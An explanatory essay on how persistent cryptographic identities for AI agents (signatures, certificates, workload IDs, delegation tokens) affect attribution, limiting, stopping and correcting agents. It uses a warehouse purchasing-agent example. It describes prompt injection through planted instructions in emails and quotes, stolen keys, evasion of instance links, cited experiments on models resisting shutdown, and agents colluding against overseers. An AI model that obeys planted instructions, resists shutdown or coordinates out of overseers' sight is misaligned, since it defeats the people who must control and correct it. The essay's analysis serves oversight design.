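# Whether Persistent Cryptographic Identity for AI Agents Strengthens or Weakens Oversight

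## What is a persistent cryptographic identity, and what does oversight need from it?

A persistent cryptographic identity is an identifier that stays the same across sessions, copies or services and that other parties can check with a cryptographic key. Websites and company servers have had such identities for decades. Researchers and standards bodies now propose them for AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little step-by-step human direction, for example by sending requests or payments. Much of the argument for this concerns oversight, meaning the ability of responsible people to see what an agent did, limit what it may do, stop it and correct it.

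### A purchasing agent and a blocked fire exit

Suppose a wholesaler of cleaning supplies runs five copies of one purchasing agent. Each copy is an instance, with its own context and interaction history. The wholesaler is their principal, the party they act for. Two instances monitor stock levels, two negotiate with suppliers, and one handles deliveries, which includes sending commands to a warehouse robot. All five can call a payment service. One morning, the staff find that the robot has stacked forty pallets of the wrong solvent, fully paid for, across a fire exit.

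An investigator starts with the logs. The supplier recorded an email address. The payment service recorded the company's API key, a secret string that any program in the building could have presented. The robot's controller recorded a network address and a time. The investigator can guess from the timestamps that these records are part of the same series of events, but cannot show it.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites survey figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use the credentials of human staff. A credential is data that a service accepts as proof of who is asking or of what they may do. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, lists such sharing among the old mistakes that agent deployments are repeating, because nobody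 can then tell who carried out a transaction.

If every order, payment and robot command had carried the same verifiable identity, the investigator could link the three logs immediately. If the wholesaler had kept the key safe, the investigator would also know that the purchasing agent did all of this, rather than the accounting software or an employee with a borrowed password. If another supplier had complained about the same identity last month, the investigator could find that complaint too. But the investigator still could not tell from the signatures which of the five instances placed the order, whether a supplier had hidden an instruction in an email, or whether anyone at the wholesaler had approved the purchase.

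### How a key signs a request

A key pair consists of a secret key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the usual procedure. The signer runs the message through a hash function to produce a short digest of fixed length, then uses the secret key to compute a signature from the digest. The recipient hashes the received message and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the resulting digest.

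RSA, one of the three methods that the standard approves, is simple enough to do by hand with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the secret key is the pair (33, 7), and the digest of the purchase order is 2. The agent's software raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. The supplier cubes 29, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the digest, so the signature is valid. In this toy version, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7. Real RSA keys use numbers more than six hundred digits long, which makes factoring impractical, and real RSA signing also pads the digest first.

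*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) specifies how to attach a signature to a web request. The signer lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, such as the address and the type of request, and usually adds a time and a label identifying which public key the recipient should fetch. UCP, a protocol for online shopping by agents, uses these signatures to guard against impersonation, tampering and the replay of captured messages.

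The list of covered parts matters because anyone along the route can change a part that the signature leaves out, and the check will still pass. The specification does not cover the body of a request directly, so the signer has to add a separate digest of the body and sign that. If the wholesaler's software omitted this step, somebody in the middle could change four pallets to forty and the signature would still verify.

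### Certificates and revocation

So far the supplier knows only that the signature matches a public key, not whose key it is. Anyone can quickly generate a key pair and attach any name to it. NIST gives the example of a stranger who signs a message with a mathematically sound key and claims that the President of the United States signed it.

A certificate closes this gap. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. A certificate authority is an organisation that others trust to check names. Before issuing a certificate to the wholesaler, the authority should check that the applicant is the wholesaler and that it holds the matching secret key. Without the second check, a dishonest applicant could attach its own name to someone else's public key and then take credit for that party's messages. The authorities, together with the rules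 and software for issuing, checking and withdrawing certificates, make up a public key infrastructure (PKI).

A certificate may need to be revoked, or declared invalid before it expires, because its secret key has leaked or a company has closed or changed hands. After that, only services that check the certificate's status will refuse it. Revocation does not destroy the secret key, stop the program that uses it, or recover money already spent.

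### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding the key signed the message. A sound certificate also shows that an authority had linked the key to a name. Anything beyond that is inference, much of which is unreliable for AI agents.

The signer might be any of the five instances, if they share the key. It might also be a thief, since Backman and colleagues warn that an attacker who steals a signing key can sign with it. Or it might be an outside firm that generated the key for the wholesaler and kept a copy.

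A signature also doesn't show whether the agent that made it has been compromised. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a supplier's email, and the agent follows them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate at about half when attackers had ten tries, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. Newer models may well do better. An agent that follows planted instructions still holds its key, so its signatures remain valid. Otsuka and colleagues say that present methods authenticate the "container" and not the "content", meaning that they verify the token or certificate but don't examine the model, its instructions or its next move. The trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech describes official security guidance with a similar example, in which a compromised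 agent can approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit log.

A valid signature also does not show that the agent had permission. Ellison and Schneier (2000) made this point about people and companies in *Ten Risks of PKI*. They observed that calling a certificate authority "trusted" means only that it looks after its own keys well. That does not establish whether to rely on its certificate for a tiny payment or a million-dollar purchase order, and they asked who had given the authority any power to grant such permissions.

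### Identity, authority, memory and disposition

Discussions of agent identity often run together four things that can vary separately.

An agent's identity specifies which agent it is, and its authority is what it may do. Two of the wholesaler's instances could share an identity even if one may spend £5,000 and the other may only read stock levels. An agent gets its authority through delegation, a recorded grant by which a principal or another agent lets it use part of their own authority. The usual rule is that each grant in a chain may narrow the permissions but never widen them. Verifying an agent's identity therefore doesn't establish whether the wholesaler allowed a particular order.

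Memory is what an agent carries forward from earlier work. Instances with the same name and key can have different memories. If only one of the two bargaining instances read the poisoned email, the other is unaffected. An operator can also wipe an instance's memory without changing its identity, leaving an agent that recalls nothing it did under that identity.

An agent's disposition is how it tends to act, which depends largely on its underlying model and instructions. If the wholesaler switches to a new model but keeps the key, the agent will look to suppliers like the one they have dealt with for a year, even though its behaviour may have changed completely. A competitor's agent that runs on the old model with similar instructions may behave much more like the one they knew. As a partial remedy, Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that the part of the identifier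 that refers to the system should change whenever the underlying model does. Even that would not make behaviour predictable, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

People are used to finding these four together. A known employee brings their memories and character to work along with their face, so an employer who recognises the face can reasonably expect the rest. In agents, the four can change separately. A track record attached to a key is therefore evidence about future conduct only to the extent that someone keeps the memory and disposition behind the key stable.

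### What oversight has to do

Oversight of an agent comes down to four tasks, and a verifiable identity does not help equally with all of them.

Oversight first needs a way to attribute actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that after an agent causes harm, investigators have to find out which system did it and who had authorised that system to act. A signature can help identify the system, but establishing who authorised it also requires a record of delegation.

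Limiting an agent's authority means setting what it may do and having services enforce those limits. An identity gives a spending cap something to attach to, but somebody still has to write the cap, and the payment service has to apply it.

An identity shared across services looks most useful for stopping an agent. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends things to buy and watch, then malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Today each site can cancel the agent's access token, but the agent can move on to other sites. If the agent showed the same ID everywhere, complaints from many sites would reach the company running it, which could shut it down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the company answering its messages. Someone must also be able to find and halt every running copy, which a key cannot do.

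Correcting an agent means repairing the damage and changing whatever caused it. The wholesaler must return the solvent, then either find the email that misled one instance and clear it from that instance's memory, or replace the model if it is too easily misled. The wholesaler can use the agent's identity to work out where to start looking. But the fault is in the agent's memory or disposition, so fixing it requires logs of what the agent read and access to the system.

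### The case in each direction

Persistent identity could strengthen oversight by connecting records that would otherwise stay separate, letting services refuse particular agents, giving people somewhere to send complaints, and making misuse riskier for those who would hide behind an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that people may be more willing to deal with an agent if they know that some person or company answers for it.

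The opposing case is that the same key concentrates risk and invites too much trust. A thief who obtains a widely accepted credential can use it in many places. Chan and colleagues, who favour IDs, warn that investigators who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse innocent users whose ID someone else has copied. They also worry that outsiders could track a long-lived instance across sites, learn about its user and try to influence the instance. Agents that can reliably recognise one another can also cooperate more easily, including in ways their overseers would not want.

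Experience with agents themselves is not yet enough to decide between these. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

### Four design choices

The proposal to "give every agent an identity" can't yet be assessed because it leaves the main decisions open. NIST asked the public about several of them in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Four choices matter most.

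- **What the identity names.** It could name the trained model, the agent as the wholesaler has configured it, a single running process, or a single grant of authority. Chan and colleagues would name the instance. Should the five copies in the warehouse have one identity or five? That depends on how one counts copies, which is harder than it sounds.

- **How long it lasts.** Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should last only as long as a task. A key that expires with each order is worth little to a thief, and on its own it builds up no history. A key that lasts for years does the reverse. A scheme can also combine the two, with a lasting identifier and short-lived keys beneath it. How long the records survive after an instance has shut down is a further decision.

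- **Who stands behind it.** The certificate might lead to the developer of the model, the company running it, the employee who gave the instruction or the wholesaler as a legal entity. More than one of them may bear some responsibility. It might also lead to nobody in particular. A pseudonym is a stable identifier that does not by itself reveal who stands behind it, and a supplier can still recognise a returning customer by one.

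- **Who can see it.** Tying an agent to a legal person does not require publishing that person's name, as Chan and colleagues stress. Car number plates work on this principle: any witness can note down the plate, while the link to a named keeper sits in a registry. The solvent supplier might learn only that some real business answers for the agent, and the investigator, with the proper authority, could find out which one.

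## What should the identity name when one agent runs as many copies?

The wholesaler's five instances have the same model, instructions and employer, but each has read different emails. Whoever designs an identity scheme has to decide which of these facts to base labels on. If labels reflect only what the instances share, outsiders can't tell the copies apart, but if each copy gets its own label, the number of labels grows quickly, since an agent can start dozens of copies of itself for one task and close them a few minutes later.

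### Five candidates

Otsuka and colleagues sort software identities into the four types already listed, from the trained model to the single grant of authority. A fifth option is for the identity to name the person or firm accountable for the agent.

A label on the model identifies its weights, the numbers that training produced. It stays accurate until someone retrains the model, so it helps a developer who finds a fault and needs to warn everyone using that version. But the wholesaler's agent and a competitor's agent get the same label if they run on the same weights. Outsiders also have trouble checking the label. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training data and test results, but a model card doesn't prove that a given service runs the model it describes.

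A label on the configured agent covers the model together with its instructions, its persona and the tools it may use. It distinguishes the wholesaler from the competitor, and the purchasing agent from the one that answers customers, but it doesn't distinguish the five copies from one another. The configured agent can also change at any time, because staff can rewrite the instructions and an attacker can in effect override them with text planted in an email.

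A workload is one program running on a particular machine under a particular account. Its identity can distinguish copies running side by side, but it expires quickly and builds up no history.

A supplier can check a grant, such as permission to spend £5,000 on solvent, without knowing what kind of software is presenting it. But the supplier can't distinguish two copies that hold the same grant, and could mistake one copy with two grants for two agents.

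A label on the wholesaler itself tells an injured party whom to sue, and nothing about which of the wholesaler's programs did the damage.

### What companies do now

Many companies have never made this choice. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a fifth of organisations give agents their own identities, while the rest rely on shared keys or staff credentials. The survey comes from Gravitee, which sells API management software and gains if the problem looks large, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general picture.

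A shared key in effect names the firm. If the wholesaler cancels the key to stop one bad instance, the other four also lose access, as does any accounting software that uses the same key. If the agent uses an employee's credential instead, the log shows a person placing the order. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) rules out both practices. A fixed API key doesn't expire and isn't tied to a particular instance. When an agent uses an employee's token, cancelling the agent's access also ends the employee's session.

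Better methods exist. Products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID give agents entries of their own in a company's directory. For software in general, the most mature option is SPIFFE, a standard for naming running programs, together with SPIRE, the software that puts it into practice. It works like this:

1. The wholesaler's engineers choose a name, such as "purchasing/negotiator" under the company's own domain. They register the properties that a program must have to receive that name, for example its user account, the cloud machine it runs on and the digest of its packaged code.
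2. SPIRE keeps a small helper program on every machine. When an instance starts up and asks for an identity, the helper inspects the running process and compares it with the registered properties.
3. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token containing the name.
4. The instance and the service it calls check each other's certificates and open an encrypted connection.

With SPIFFE, the engineers don't have to copy a long-lived password into each instance, and a rogue program on the same machine can't get the negotiator's identity just by requesting it. The payments company Block already runs SPIFFE in production alongside related standards.

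Workload identity can distinguish 1,000 copies of an agent only if engineers register something that differs between them. Otsuka and colleagues say it identifies the specific execution making a request, but copies with the same code and the same account satisfy the same conditions, so by default they receive the same name.

One server program may handle hundreds of conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between chips in different data centres. If one conversation contains a poisoned email, the workload identity can lead an investigator to a server that was also handling hundreds of unaffected conversations.

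OAuth, the standard through which people let one program use their account on another service, assigns each program a client identifier. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a session where two working groups discussed OAuth at the November 2026 San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants acknowledged that people have been imprecise about whether the identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it.

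Sharif's proposal is a draft of a kind that anyone may submit to the IETF, and it does not commit the IETF to anything. It requires two instances running at the same time to have different identities, even if their code is the same. Yet its sample "passport", for a purchasing bot, is valid for three months. That would suit a long-running agent, but an instance that exists for two minutes needs a much shorter-lived passport, issued automatically. Giving each conversation its own identity would also add to the large number of machine identities that companies already have. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities that found 144 of them in companies for every human one.

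Flanagan is less sure that everyone needs to know which copy is calling. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the service it calls may only need to know whether the sub-agent has permission. That seems right for the service, but someone investigating afterwards needs to know which copy acted, and can find out only if somebody labelled the copies beforehand.

### Where one instance ends and another begins

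Chan and colleagues define an instance as a user together with a history of interaction. The user may be a person, a group or another program. Usually, one chat session is one instance.

Chan and colleagues draw the boundary around each instance because a stranger would mainly want to know about the one it is dealing with. If a negotiating instance malfunctioned an hour ago, a supplier about to deal with it has reason to care, since whatever went wrong may still be in its context. A malfunction in another customer's session normally makes no difference to that supplier. The separation is imperfect because instances can affect each other by exchanging messages or spending from the same bank account. Chan and colleagues also concede that instances on the same processor might interfere with each other through software errors.

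Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The deployer, the company that runs the system for users, would assign both. Suppose a buyer at the wholesaler opens a negotiating session on Monday, and the session gets a new instance identifier. If the buyer reloads the saved conversation on Tuesday, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the session keep Monday's identifier, because incidents on Monday could still explain its behaviour on Tuesday.

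Then the buyer dislikes a counter-offer and asks the agent to write it again, but carries on with both versions. The conversation has now branched. Neither version affects the other from here on, so each should have its own identifier, with a link back to their common ancestor. (By the same logic, a buyer who loads Monday's conversation twice and runs both copies has created a branch, and the rule for reloading can't apply to both.)

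Next, the buyer uses the deployer's tools to combine the two negotiators into one system that weighs their advice. This composite gets a new identifier with links to both parts, since they can still run separately. Finally, the wholesaler fine-tunes the model by training it further on past negotiations. This can change its behaviour, so the system part of the identifier changes, with a link to the old one.

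Links between instances matter more than where one instance ends and another begins. If someone copies instance A's conversation to start instance C, C could be called a new instance or a continuation of A. Chan and colleagues point out that the choice makes no difference if the two are linked, because anyone dealing with C can find the same relevant history either way. Links would also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates. If one instance ran a manipulation campaign through a separate sub-agent for each target, the links would connect those sub-agents to their source.

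Users can easily avoid the links. A user can paste an old conversation into a fresh session, and the deployer's system will record a new instance with no ancestors. If the user combines the outputs of two instances in a program on their own computer, the deployer may never learn that the composite exists. The deployer could look for suspicious similarities between a user's sessions, but that means analysing what people type, which Chan and colleagues think may be justified only where the stakes are high. If people run the whole agent on their own machines, there is no deployer to apply these rules.

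So the scheme works well for honest users and accidents. But when someone wants a clean record, the instance label will be accurate while the history behind it will be missing.

### Naming a company instead of counting copies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would avoid most of the counting. They imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because one of these AIs has used a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the records.

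Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity, which divides the AI systems themselves into stable units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the right one. They want both because a human owner often can't foresee or prevent what an agent does, and punishing only the owner in those cases deters very little.

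One argument for thick identity uses a pair of twins. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna. Punishing Anna will never change Betty's behaviour. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them prospers, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work. Whether to count copies as one agent or several therefore depends on whether they share goals.

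For AI systems this is very hard to establish. Seventeen copies might pursue one goal or compete with each other, and agents from different developers might cooperate as closely as copies do. Two instances can also behave alike for different reasons. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that they were the only copy and would never run again. They take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to their copies. The evidence is weak, because telling a model this also makes shutdown sound more final.

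The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered company that AI systems run and publicly identified humans own. It can hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. An AI manager holds the company's master key and uses it to issue limited tokens. In the household example, instance 1 may inspect network settings, instance 5 may research optimisation services but not pay for them, and instance 12 may spend up to $100. A bank checks the token and its limit. It doesn't need to know whether instances 5 and 12 are "the same" agent, because anything done with a valid token legally counts as the A-corp's own act.

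Thick identity is then supposed to emerge by itself. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds both. A sensible manager will therefore give broad powers only to systems that share its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money, and the A-corps that survive will act like coherent agents.

The thin half of this works for purchases. The solvent supplier could trace a signed order from the token to the master key, then to the A-corp and its owner, which is a clear improvement on a shared API key. The break-in that motivates the proposal is a harder case, because the agents got onto the contractor's network with default passwords, and a router that accepts a default password doesn't require an A-corp token. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for capable agents. Even then, an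 agent with a valid token could do something illegal without presenting it.

The tokens also bring back the question of whether to identify individual copies, which the A-corp was meant to avoid. If the manager gives all seventeen copies the same token, the record shows which company acted but not which copy. If each copy gets its own, the tokens serve as instance labels, which the bank can ignore but whoever has to find and repair the faulty copy will need.

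The thick identity half of the proposal is a forecast. Arbel and colleagues support it by analogy with human firms, but those can survive for decades with departments that work against each other. Bankruptcy removes a badly organised A-corp only after it has failed, and perhaps after it has hurt someone. The proposal is also awkward for oversight, because humans would know who owns the company but an AI manager would decide which other systems may act for it.

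### Robots and security chips

Robots can also be hard to identify, even though each has one body, because a single agent can command ten of them and the software on each can change every month.

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes that a robot's identity should survive new software, a replacement arm, a new operator and even a new chassis. Chan and colleagues do nearly the opposite, changing the system part of the identifier whenever the model changes. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter scheme that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the identity document, so that any modification of the model invalidates the identity. A robot under this scheme would lose its accident record with every model update. But if the identity survives every update, a good record may belong to software that the owner has since deleted.

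Drake ties the identity to a security chip holding a manufacturer-certified key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract or copy. The robot enrols in a registry when it leaves the factory or enters service. A later buyer can check it against the manufacturer's delivery list to detect a substitution. Current fleet management systems for robots offer little of this. Under VDA 5050, a standard for sending commands to automated vehicles, the fleet manager assigns each vehicle an identifier that isn't recognized at other sites, and the vehicle doesn't have to prove that the identifier is its own.

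The chip identifies the machine. In a separate check of the software, it records hashes of the programs that load as the robot starts. In the wholesaler's warehouse, neither check would identify the purchasing agent, which runs in a data centre and sends commands over the network. The chip can show which robot blocked the fire exit, but the controller must also store the signed command so that people can find out who sent the robot there.

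Drake's rules let one identity use many chips, but within a given registry each chip can only ever belong to one identity. An operator with ten robots could enrol them all under the agent's identity, but they would then share that name permanently. The operator could instead give each robot its own identity and record separately which agent commands it. The second option looks better, since a robot will probably outlast several agents.

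The same rule limits what chips can do for agents without bodies. If 1,000 instances run on a server with one security chip, they must share its identity or fall back on software keys, which the draft puts in its lowest tier of trust. Virtual chips don't solve this, because whoever controls the server's virtual machines can create as many as they like. Drake also runs a company that issues these identities. The draft reports only about twenty test enrolments, on ordinary computers and security keys, so its provisions for robots still need testing.

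### One bad order under six labels

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent now runs as 1,000 instances of one large model. Instance 417 creates three sub-agents on a cheaper model, one to compare freight quotes, one to read safety sheets and one to check customs rules. The freight sub-agent reads a quote containing a planted instruction and reports that forty pallets cost the same to ship as four. Instance 417 orders forty and tells the warehouse robot, which runs its manufacturer's navigation model, to stack them by the fire exit.

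| What the identity names | Labels needed | What an investigator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 3 | Which models took part | Whose agent it was |
| Configured agent | 5 | That the purchasing agent placed the order | Which of its 1,000 copies did so |
| Running instance, with ancestor links | 1,004 | That instance 417 placed the order, and which sub-agents it had created | Whether anyone had authorised the purchase |
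| Delegated grant | One for each permission | Who allowed the spending, and up to what limit | Which copy acted, if several held the same grant |
| Accountable firm or A-corp | 1 | Who has to settle with the supplier | Which program went wrong |
| Robot hardware | 1 | Which robot moved the pallets, and its record under earlier owners | Who sent the command |

The supplier needs only the firm's label to get paid. The wholesaler's engineers need the instance label to know which four sets of logs to open and whose memory to clear. The safety inspector needs the robot's label and the stored command. A workable scheme would therefore give the firm and the configured agent lasting names, put short-lived instance labels beneath them, and name the robot separately. The supplier would see only the firm and the grant unless something went wrong.

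Software can issue most of the extra labels automatically, but keeping them connected is harder. If a staff member had pasted instance 417's conversation into a fresh session just before the order, the supplier would have received a valid signature from instance 1,001, and the engineers would have found no link to the three sub-agents.

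## How would agent identity schemes work, and who uses them?

Instance 1,001 signed its order correctly, but the signature didn't help the engineers because no record connected it to the three sub-agents. Designers of agent identities disagree about whether an agent's identifier should link to facts about the agent, a user's permission or a registered owner. The choice also affects who can check the identity and who can end it.

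### What the identifier leads to

Chan and colleagues propose the loosest design. Their ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string for one instance, and attributes, which can be any information that might help someone deal with that instance. For one of the wholesaler's negotiators, the attributes might include past complaints, the model's safety test results, the deployer's name and a list of the sub-agents the negotiator has started. The design is based on an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance history.

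Different people would see different parts of the ID. The supplier would receive the ID along with the agent's messages, while a regulator might get it later from the supplier's records. The user's legal name might be visible only to the authorities. The ID could stay on file after the instance shuts down. Chan and colleagues don't specify how long, but they point to the fixed periods for which banks must keep records.

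An attacker could try to alter an ID in transit, invent one and claim that the deployer wrote it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and checking the deployer's signature exposes an invented ID. Misuse of a genuine ID is harder to prevent, because anyone who has seen the ID can copy it. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each of the agent's outputs, much as the C2PA standard attaches a record of origin to a photograph. Even then, the supplier has to trust whoever filled in the attributes, because a deployer can leave out the complaints and still produce a verifiable ID.

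In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) start from the user instead. They build on OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which a provider vouches for a user to other websites. A buyer at the wholesaler would sign in to such a provider, register the purchasing agent there and issue a delegation token, a signed list of what the agent may do. The agent would then have three tokens, covering the buyer's identity, its own identity and its permissions. The supplier could check them with the provider.

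One of their examples shows why this information might be useful to a service. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and opens a patient's whole file, including a specialist's video. The agent can only read text, so it skips the video and produces a diagnosis without it. If the credentials had identified the agent and its limits, the portal could have prompted a human to watch the video.

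South and colleagues want permissions written in a structured format, because a model can misread an ordinary sentence, or an attacker can manipulate how the model interprets it. Users could still type something like "work on project Alpha but stay out of the financial folders", which a language model would turn into access rules for them to approve. But this again relies on a language model's interpretation, now at the sensitive step of writing the rules, and South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may mistranslate the request or be attacked.

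*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes the tightest link between an agent and a legal person. They are concerned that many limited agents, by trading skills and services, could together reach a general intelligence that none of them has alone, so they would keep such agents inside a controlled market. To enter, an agent would need a unique cryptographic identifier, such as a public key, listed in a central tamper-proof directory with its owner's verified legal identity. The same rule would cover any agents it helps create. If an agent broke trust, the market could revoke its credentials, freeze its deposit and flag its entire transaction history for investigation.

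This works because the market is closed to unregistered agents. On the open internet, a solvent supplier who wants the sale may well accept an unregistered buyer. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the market is economically useful only if it can affect the outside world, but that every channel to the outside is also a possible escape route.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) do without a central directory. The agent's software generates a key pair and derives the identifier from the public key, so whoever holds the secret key can prove control of the identifier. Anyone can look up the public key, usually through a blockchain, and third parties such as auditors can issue signed statements about the identifier. (ERC-8004, a proposed registry for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, similarly lets anyone create an entry.)

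*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) adds three things to the DID: a hash of the model's weights, a record of the agent's behaviour and a time-limited delegation from a human owner. In its main example, Alice lets a trading bot make trades of up to $50,000 for thirty days. The bot normally responds in about 200 milliseconds, and a difference of more than 45 milliseconds sets off an alarm. On day 15 the response time is 280 milliseconds, and Alice revokes the permission while a $50,000 trade is waiting to go through. Large trades must wait for 64 blocks of the blockchain, about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice can stop the trade if she revokes the permission within just under nine minutes of the trade's submission.

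The alarm is the weak part. Outsiders can't recompute the hash from a running agent because the owner keeps the weights private, so the system has to infer a change of model from behaviour. Ramil and colleagues prove that the system will detect any swap that pushes a monitored measurement past its threshold, but this is nearly true by definition. They accept that a subtler swap would go undetected. A copy of the same model fine-tuned to cheat would probably respond just as quickly, while a slow network could cause a false alarm. Monitoring more kinds of behaviour would help, but it would also reveal more about how the agent works.

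In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) matches these approaches to different settings. A company could give its internal agents ordinary workload identities with added details about the model. An agent acting for a user could have an identity derived from that user's session. Organisations that work together could agree to accept each other's identities, and agents that share no authority could manage their own keys. South also warns that if every vendor builds its own system, one agent may need dozens of identities.

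| Proposal | What the identifier leads to | Who issues it | Who can check it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Facts about one instance | The deployer | Parties dealing with the agent, with some details only for authorities | The instance stops, but the record may stay on file |
| South and colleagues | A user and a list of permissions | An identity provider, with the user granting permissions | Services that accept the provider | The user cancels the permission |
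| South (white paper) | A workload, a user's session or the agent's own key | An employer, an identity provider or the agent | Depends on the setting | The issuer revokes the credentials, then deletes the identity everywhere |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A verified legal owner | A central market directory | Market participants and overseers | The market revokes the credentials |
| Ramil and colleagues | A model hash, a behaviour record and an owner's key | The agent's software, with the owner signing the delegation | Anyone who can read the blockchain | The delegation expires or the owner revokes it, but the identifier remains |

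### One signed web request

A much simpler form of identity is already in use on the web. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests using HTTP Message Signatures, a specification by Backman and colleagues that the IETF published as RFC 9421. Such an agent would sign its request for a price list when it visits the solvent supplier's website.

1. Long before the visit, OpenAI generates a key pair and publishes the public key on its own website.
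2. The agent's software prepares the request and chooses which parts to sign. These should include the supplier's domain name, so that nobody can reuse the signature on another site.
3. The software writes out those parts as a short text, one to a line. It adds the time, an expiry time and a label for the key, then signs the text with the secret key.
4. It attaches two headers to the request. "Signature-Input" lists the signed parts, the times and the key label, and "Signature" contains the signature itself.
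5. The supplier's server reads the list and rebuilds the text from the request that actually arrived. It fetches OpenAI's public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a signed part along the way, the texts differ and the check fails.
6. If the signature is valid and still in date, the server applies the supplier's own policy, which might be to let the agent in, slow it down or turn it away.

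The supplier now knows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, whatever network address it arrived from. Without a signature, websites mostly rely on network addresses and on the "user agent" string, a line of text containing a program's name, which any other program can copy.

Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal, is based on the same kind of signature. It may be more like a staff uniform than the "passport for agents" that South's white paper calls it, because the signature identifies the platform but not the user. The supplier can't tell which user sent the agent, which conversation it belongs to or whether anyone approved the visit. If one session misbehaves, the supplier can block every ChatGPT Agent session, or complain to OpenAI and hope the company can match the request to its own logs.

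### From a buyer to a sub-agent

An agent needs permission to spend money, though not to read a public price list. Agents mostly get this permission through OAuth, and a well-run chain of delegation would work as follows.

The buyer signs in and allows the purchasing agent to spend up to £5,000 on solvent by Friday and to ask for freight quotes. The wholesaler's authorisation server issues the agent an OAuth token with the buyer's identifier in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent's in the "act" (actor) field. South distinguishes delegation from impersonation by whether the token identifies both.

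The agent then starts a sub-agent to compare freight quotes. It sends its own token to the authorisation server and requests a more limited one, in a procedure called token exchange. The new token still names the buyer as the subject, but it names the freight sub-agent as the current actor and records the purchasing agent as the previous actor. It lets the sub-agent request quotes from three named carriers for the next ten minutes, but not spend money. This follows the usual rule that each grant may only narrow the permissions, which South's white paper calls scope attenuation.

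Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions helps if a carrier's quote contains a planted instruction to buy something. The sub-agent may try to obey it, but the payment service will refuse its token. Narrowing doesn't limit how the sub-agent's reports influence its parent, so it wouldn't have prevented the forty-pallet incident. In that case, the freight sub-agent bought nothing but passed a false price to instance 417, which had permission to spend.

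Token exchange needs a trip to the server for every sub-agent, which takes time. Some newer formats let the agent narrow a token by itself. In one called macaroons, the server starts with a secret key *k* and computes a code from the original permission:

*c₁ = H(k, "buy solvent, request quotes")*

*H* is a keyed hash function, which is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. To narrow the permission, the agent adds a line and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

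*c₂ = H(c₁, "quotes only")*

The agent gives the sub-agent both lines of text but only the new code, *c₂*. The sub-agent can add restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "quotes only", because that would require *c₁*, which it has never seen and can't work out from *c₂*. The server knows *k*, so it can check the final code by redoing the calculation. But an ordinary macaroon records only the limits, not who added them.

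Cancelling such tokens is also difficult. The server may not know that the sub-agent's token exists, so if the buyer withdraws the purchasing agent's access, the tokens further down aren't immediately cancelled. South's white paper calls this problem largely unsolved. One partial remedy is to limit each token to a fixed number of requests, such as twenty, which limits the harm it can do before it is cancelled.

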